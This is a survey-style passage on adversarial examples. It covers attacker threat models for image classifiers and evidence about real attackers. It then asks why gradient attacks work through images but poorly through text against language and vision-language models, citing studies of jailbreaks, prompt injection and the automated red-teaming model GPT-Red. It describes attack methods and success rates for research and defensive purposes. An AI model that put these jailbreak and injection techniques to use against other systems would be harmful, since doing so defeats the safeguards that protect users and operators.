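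Other reasons to study small perturbations don't involve an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search is more likely to find it. Small perturbations also expose a difference between networks and people that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. Gilmer and colleagues accept such reasons and suggest that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

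### Attackers with more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can notice | no compelling example found |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
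| Anything that carries the required content | image spam, malware |
| Anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes unnoticeable and found none. A less noticeable change often helps the attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who fails with a tiny change can try a larger one. For example, people who stream a match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border, because their viewers don't mind.

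Attacks with large, visible changes have worked in the physical world. Stickers on stop signs have fooled road-sign classifiers, and specially made glasses have fooled face recognition. Adversarial patches, which are conspicuous images placed in the scene, can also fool classifiers. These attacks make large changes to a limited area, so $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure robustness to them.

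Gilmer and colleagues doubt that criminals would use adversarial stickers or glasses. Knocking a stop sign over is easier than designing stickers, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs even without such attacks. At a guarded entrance, a good mask that fools both the camera and the guard is more useful to an attacker than glasses that fool only the camera. This argument is about attackers' incentives, and the network still makes the errors.

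Their experiments on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues are stronger evidence. In one attack, they could set background pixels to any value but could not change the digit or a narrow margin around it, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another, they drew a straight line across the image at a random position and angle. This attack did not use the network's weights, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. The digits remained legible in both cases. The same network has 88.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 0.3.

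An attacker who is free to choose the image may not need to perturb it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network with the record robust accuracy is more vulnerable to this attack than the best ordinary classifier. It labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacker needs about 16 images on average, compared with about 250 for the ordinary classifier, which is about 99.6% accurate.

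Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and said so in the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM predictably makes an undefended network misclassify almost any image. The test set attack is also useless to someone who needs a particular image mislabelled, such as a person trying to get one banned photograph past a filter.

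### Evidence about real attackers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for gradient attacks outside the laboratory and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The researchers also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling among these tricks.

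Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to attackers choosing the working method that takes the least effort and money. A gradient attack requires expertise and access that the old tricks do not. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing, using 320 and 608 queries. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so the query counts did not reflect how long the work took. Academic papers rarely consider the effort and money an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

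Real systems also contain more than a classifier. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, such as those that depend on many queries. An attacker has to pass every layer and may never learn which one stopped the attempt.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence cannot show that no attacker uses gradients. They call the demand for such proof a *probatio diabolica*, a requirement to prove a negative, and recommend research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact. Their phishing sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. Biggio and Roli argued that a sensible attacker aims for a confident wrong answer, and a gradient attack that achieved one would not have been in the sample.

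Eykholt and colleagues discuss four further cases:

- Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, left source code and credentials on a misconfigured server. A finder could have downloaded information about its models and run a white-box attack.
- Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in email headers. Outside researchers used the scores to train a substitute model and design messages that evaded the original.
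- Researchers at Kaspersky trained a substitute for the company's own malware detector by querying it, then evaded the detector with examples made on the substitute.
- Two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to pass the tax system's face recognition, feeding the images in through a modified phone.

Only the last example is a crime, and as far as the description shows, it involved no gradients. But the first shows that model details can leak, and the next two show that query access can be enough to build a substitute model. They support the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

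Eykholt and colleagues accept that a perfectly secure model would be ideal, but argue that researchers examine defences far more strictly than attacks. Their example is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the detector. With 30% of a week's access log, the attacker would know about 24,700 entries, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140 from their own work. Someone with enough technical access to learn the rest could probably bypass the detector.

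The case against gradient attacks can be even stronger outside image classification. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies systems that detect network intrusions. It calls gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders cannot query the detector and the features of network traffic constrain one another. It also repeats the finding that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

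A company has reason to spend its money elsewhere when an attack is rare, but researchers have less reason to ignore it, because attackers may turn to harder methods once defenders have blocked the easy ones. Attacks can also become easier to carry out. Language-model agents can already run PGD against some published defences, which reduces the expertise an attacker needs.

### When the true label changes

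Automatic scoring relies on the assumption that perturbations within the budget don't change an image's true label. The assumption clearly fails for an $\ell_\infty$ budget above 0.5, which allows any image to be turned uniform grey. It can also fail at commonly used budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the adversarial images that the record CIFAR-10 network got wrong at 8/255 and rejected more than a quarter as no longer matching their original labels. Standard scoring still counts these as the network's errors.

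The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A change may alter what a person sees while the network's label stays the same, and standard scoring then counts the answer as correct. Suppose an MNIST image shows a 1 as a vertical white stroke, two pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the side does not change the digit. Adding a horizontal grey bar at the top, two pixels high and eight wide, may turn it into a 7:

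| Change to the 1 | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stroke by one pixel | 1.0 | 6.3 | still a 1 |
| Add a bar with brightness 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | possibly a faint 7 |

The harmless change is much larger in both norms than the one that may alter the digit. The bar is just within the usual MNIST budget. A network whose first layer ignores pixel values below 0.5, much as the thresholding filters in the PGD-trained MNIST network do, receives the same signal with or without the bar, so it still classifies the image as a 1. If people read the image as a 7, the network is wrong, but its robust accuracy does not fall.

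Suppose a perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label. A classifier that agrees with people everywhere will change its label too, so the standard test will count it as not robust on that image. To pass the test, a classifier must mislabel the altered image. Beyond a certain budget, higher robust accuracy can therefore mean that the network's label stays the same when the true label changes.

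PGD cannot find such cases because it searches for changes in the network's answer and has no loss function for changes in a person's answer. The check by Bartoldson and colleagues would not have found them either, since it covered only images that the network had labelled wrongly. Measuring how often they occur on photographs at 8/255 therefore requires human judges, which the usual evaluation does not include.

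### Measuring what the norm ball leaves out

Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing networks on families of changes that preserve content, such as lines, backgrounds and shifts, and keeping some families out of training. The test would measure whether robustness extends to changes the developers did not prepare for. It would not find the worst case, and people would have to decide which changes preserve content, but its results would not depend on how well an optimiser searched.

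How often attacks occur also affects which network is better. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, $c$ the accuracy that a robust network loses on ordinary images, and $g$ the accuracy it gains under attack. If all errors are equally costly, the robust network makes fewer of them when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

When the record robust CIFAR-10 network is compared with the best ordinary one, $c$ is about 5.9 points, and $g$ is about 73.7 points if attacks reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The robust network is then better only if more than 7.4% of inputs are adversarial. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defended network, with a threshold of 7.1%. The threshold is much lower when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error.

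Standard evaluations also leave out defences in the surrounding system. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 defences against adversarial examples in the ART library either filter the input or change the model. They then tested a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two images differ by no more than about 8/255. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD caused a wrong label before the alarm in 6 of 100 trials, and Square Attack did so in 24. With a more elaborate monitor, PGD succeeded in 7 trials and Square Attack in 13. Sending enough unrelated images between the attack queries defeated the second monitor almost every time, but required many more queries.

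The PGD result depends on the attacker sending every intermediate image to the monitored system. A white-box attacker with a copy of the network would run the whole search privately and submit only the final image, which gives the monitor nothing to compare. The perturbations also probably grew beyond the 8/255 budget over repeated rounds, because without a monitor both attacks succeeded on all 100 images, although the same network kept 51.6% accuracy under PGD in the ordinary test. The experiment is better evidence that monitoring can hinder attackers who depend on queries than that it can replace a robust model.

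## Which conditions hold for text and for models that read images and text

PGD attacks on image classifiers rely on five conditions: pixel values can change by tiny amounts, the gradient from output to input is a useful guide to which changes to make, a number such as the loss can serve as a proxy for the attacker's goal, a norm limits the allowed changes, and a program can check whether the label is wrong. Language models meet only some of these conditions, so comparing them with classifiers helps identify what made image attacks easy.

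A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token and uses these vectors to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Vision-language models also accept images. A network called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text vectors.

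| Condition | Image classifier | Text given to a language model | Image given to a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs can change by tiny amounts | yes | no | yes |
| The gradient is a useful guide | yes, unless the defence masks it | unreliable for choosing tokens | usually |
| A number matches the goal | nearly | for narrow goals | for narrow goals |
| The allowed changes have a limit | a norm | usually none | a norm, if the evaluator sets one |
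| A program can check success | yes | for narrow goals | for narrow goals |

The two right-hand columns differ mainly in the first two rows, so comparing text attacks with image attacks on the same language model is close to an experiment on those two conditions.

### A gradient that points between tokens

Backpropagation can compute gradients for a language model's input token vectors, just as it can for an image classifier's pixels. But the vocabulary contains only a fixed set of vectors, and a small step away from one of them produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

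Suppose the attacker may replace one token, each token's vector has two entries $(u,v)$, and the attack succeeds when

$$g(u,v) = 0.1 - 0.8u + 0.9u^2 + 0.3v - 0.5v^2$$

is negative. The search starts at token A, where the gradient is $(-0.8,\ 0.3)$. The only other tokens are B and C:

| Point | Token | $g$ predicted from the gradient at A | True $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
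| (0.4, 0) | none | −0.22 | −0.076 |
| (1, 0) | B | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | C | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The point $(0.4, 0)$ would succeed if the attacker could submit it, but its nearest token is A, so rounding to a token undoes the step. Ranking the tokens by the gradient puts B first and C last, although B is worse than A and C is the only token that works. Trying every token finds C in three forward passes, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens for each position.

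Image files are discrete too, but neighbouring pixel values are only 1/255 apart. Rounding moves a value by at most half of that, which is one-sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding can undo a minimal perturbation, but it seldom undoes a larger one. Gradient attacks can therefore work on discrete inputs, provided the inputs are close enough together for the gradient at one to give a good estimate of how the loss changes at the next.

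The number of possible inputs matters less, although Rando and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, give the vast space of possible texts as one reason why attacks on language models are hard to optimise. There are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, while up to $10^{3780}$ images lie within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 image. PGD works on the larger set because each gradient gives a direction for changing all 3,072 values at once.

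An attacker can make the problem continuous again by replacing each choice of token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusting the probabilities by gradient. *GhostPrompt* (2026) does this, but still describes discrete text optimisation as inherently difficult. The attacker must eventually submit actual tokens, so the distributions have to stay close to real token choices. Other attacks use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best-known attack of this kind takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, more than 30 times the forward passes in a full AutoAttack run on one image.

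Using the gradient can make a token search less successful, even when it only shortlists candidates. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a token search with and without gradients against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, defended by a filter that rejects improbable text. Within 100 steps, the search succeeded on 88.0% of 50 test requests without gradients and 42.7% with them. Every run with gradients did worse than every run without them, but the size of the difference is uncertain, because the three runs with gradients ranged from 4% to 82% and the experiment covers one model and one defence.

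### The same kind of model, attacked through text and images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built problems with known solutions to test whether text attacks failed because the search was weak. They put many short token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it a closing bracket. The researchers chose rare outputs, with a probability of about one in a million, and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced the chosen output. Brute force had already found a solution to every problem, so an attack could fail only because its search was too weak.

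They used GPT-2, a small language model, because brute force was too expensive on larger ones. ARCA and GBDA were leading white-box text attacks at the time:

| Search | Problems solved | Solved with ten times as many tokens to change |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Three of the five conditions held: the goal was exact, the number of tokens was limited, and a program could check the answer. Both attacks still failed on most problems. This is strong evidence against those two algorithms, though a better discrete search might do well on the same problems.

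For images, Carlini and colleagues ran PGD through entire vision-language models to make each model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The search started from random noise and took at most 500 steps, with no effective limit on the size of the change. It succeeded every time on all four models, with average $\ell_2$ changes between 0.86 and 3.91. They did not try the problems with known solutions on images, so the 11% and 100% results differ in model and goal as well as input type.

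The same study also used text attacks to elicit toxic phrases from the same collection. On Vicuna, a language model trained against toxic output, these attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, even though they could change 30 tokens. Mini GPT-4, one of the vision-language models, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and PGD on its image input never failed. The two kinds of attack had similar goals and faced the same language model, but an image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do.

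*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compares image and text attacks on the same model family, Meta's Chameleon, with the same objective. Chameleon models convert images into tokens with a function that has no useful derivative, so the image attack replaces it with a continuous approximation, an idea related to the one Athalye and colleagues used against image defences. The attack images elicited harmful information for 72.5% of prompts, outperforming the optimised text while using a third of the compute.

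The images also took up 50 times as many tokens as the text, so the advantage could come from continuous optimisation, control over more of the input, or both. In the GPT-2 results, ARCA stayed below 31% even with ten times as many tokens, which suggests that extra tokens explain only part of the advantage. A cleaner test would restrict the image attack to a small patch or give the text attack as many tokens as the image.

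An image attacker doesn't need exact gradients. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) compares a white-box gradient attack on MiniGPT-4 with one that estimates a direction from the model's outputs. The table gives success rates for four categories of harmful request, with the white-box result first:

| Limit on the image change | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Existential risk |
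|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 61.5% / 50.0% | 58.9% / 60.0% | 80.0% / 80.0% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| 32/255 | 70.0% / 61.5% | 74.4% / 71.4% | 87.3% / 80.0% | 73.3% / 50.0% |
| none | 78.5% / 80.0% | 91.1% / 90.0% | 84.0% / 80.0% | 63.3% / 60.0% |

The black-box attack came close in most cases, but its optimisation took 10 to 30 hours, depending on the model. Access to the weights therefore saves a lot of time but isn't essential. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of continuous inputs from that of usable gradients, because estimating a direction from small input changes also requires the output to respond smoothly to them.

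White-box access to the vision encoder alone can be enough to attack a vision language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes small perturbations using only the encoder and uses them to change the model's text output. Its threat model covers attackers who prepare an image on a public encoder and then use it against another system that contains the same encoder.

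PGD also works on vision-language models when the attacker only wants a wrong answer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran it on the image input of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision and measured accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures. This task resembles image classification because a program can check each answer against reference answers. Accuracy fell for both models. Llama 3.2 Vision had lower accuracy without an attack but lost less under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. The smaller drop could come from its lower starting accuracy or from masked gradients, so the comparison doesn't establish which model is more robust.

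### Goals, limits and checks

There is no formula for how harmful a model's output is, as there is for a classifier's loss. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers therefore optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request. An attack can raise this probability and still get a useless answer. They argue more broadly that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those with image classifiers, and they doubt that another decade of research will bring meaningful progress if it continues this way.

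Because harm is hard to define, it is also hard to check for. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the output. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless, and that attacks can fool the judge too. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get an almost perfect score and still fail wherever the judge fails. Evaluators also have to measure how useful the model remains, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. For an image classifier, they can measure usefulness by accuracy on unaltered images.

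The limit on changes is missing for a different reason. A jailbreak has no labelled original to stay close to, since the developer wants to prevent the harmful output whatever the input. One can still count changed tokens. Chen and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to text and, for a smoothed safety detector based on GPT-4o, certified its output against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. But a few tokens, or even a single word, can reverse the meaning of a sentence, just as a faint bar can turn a 1 into a 7. They note that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a detector that changes its answer may be right.

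The unlimited-budget test for gradient masking doesn't carry over to text either. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that even unlimited attacks on language models often fail without considerable manual effort. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence about the particular defence.

Prompt injection is easier to specify. Rando and colleagues accept that its goal is often clear, because a program can check whether the model sent an email it should not have. The threat model can also limit where the attacker writes instead of how much, for example to a single web page the model will read.

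### The case for narrower problems

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in 2025, but they see the move to language models as a chance to start again with better methods. They propose measuring one kind of harm at a time, starting with kinds that a program can recognise, such as slurs. They also suggest testing attack algorithms on goals that are known to be achievable. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when the input contains a hidden trigger, and an attack would succeed if it found an input that made the model reveal the key. The GPT-2 problems from 2023 also have exact goals and guaranteed solutions. Evaluators can use such tests to compare search methods without first agreeing on what counts as harm.

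They also give arguments against their proposal. Researchers may improve at artificial tasks while deployed systems stay vulnerable, much as classifiers that resist norm-bounded attacks can fail on colour changes or bad weather. People found that simple rewordings of harmful requests got past most leading models, a weakness automated attacks had missed. Rapid progress in language models could also make results from small, simplified settings obsolete.

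The two position papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, and accept loosely defined ones when the aim is to expose an immediate danger. They discuss the opposing view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not label every input correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, so it remains hard to define what the model must never produce.

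### Automated search compared with human testers

On image classifiers, simple algorithms such as PGD find adversarial examples far more effectively than people can. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite for language models in 2025. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They considered gradient attacks on text still unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly, such as evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attacks. On a subset of the test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every case at least one of the more than 500 participants in a competition succeeded.

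Newer results favour automated search. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method found failures in GPT-OSS-20B at a higher rate than manual testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack other models. When tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection contest, it succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5, without this training, roughly matched the humans when it had one attempt and no access to the target.

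The comparison doesn't control for effort, because GPT-Red could query the target repeatedly and revise its attack. OpenAI also evaluated its own system. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. Even so, the 2025 finding that people are better attackers no longer holds for every kind of attack on language models.

GPT-Red learned from rewards and does not follow gradients from the target's output to its input. For many of the prompt-injection tasks, a program could check whether the attack had worked. An exact check can therefore support automated search where the gradient is of little use, but this takes much more compute. OpenAI used about as much compute to train GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, whereas PGD needs no training.

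### Which conditions the experiments separate

The evidence is strongest for closely spaced inputs and a usable gradient together. Text attacks failed on the GPT-2 problems although the other three conditions held, and attacks on Vicuna and Chameleon worked much better through images than through text. None of these experiments separates the two conditions, and in the image comparisons the attacker also controlled more of the input. Running the GPT-2 problems with freely adjustable token vectors would help, because it would remove the restriction to real tokens while keeping the model, the goal and the number of positions the same.

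The 2023 text attacks had an exact objective and an automatic check, but these were not enough to make them work. GPT-Red's results suggest that both conditions help when a search has enough compute. However, its developers did not compare it with an otherwise identical system that had a vaguer goal or a less reliable check, so how much each condition contributes is unknown.

Limiting the allowed changes cannot make an attack easier to find, because it only removes options. With practically no limit, PGD succeeded on every vision-language model in the 2023 study. A limit is still needed for measurement, because without one researchers cannot compare models by robust accuracy at a given budget, smallest perturbation or certified radius.
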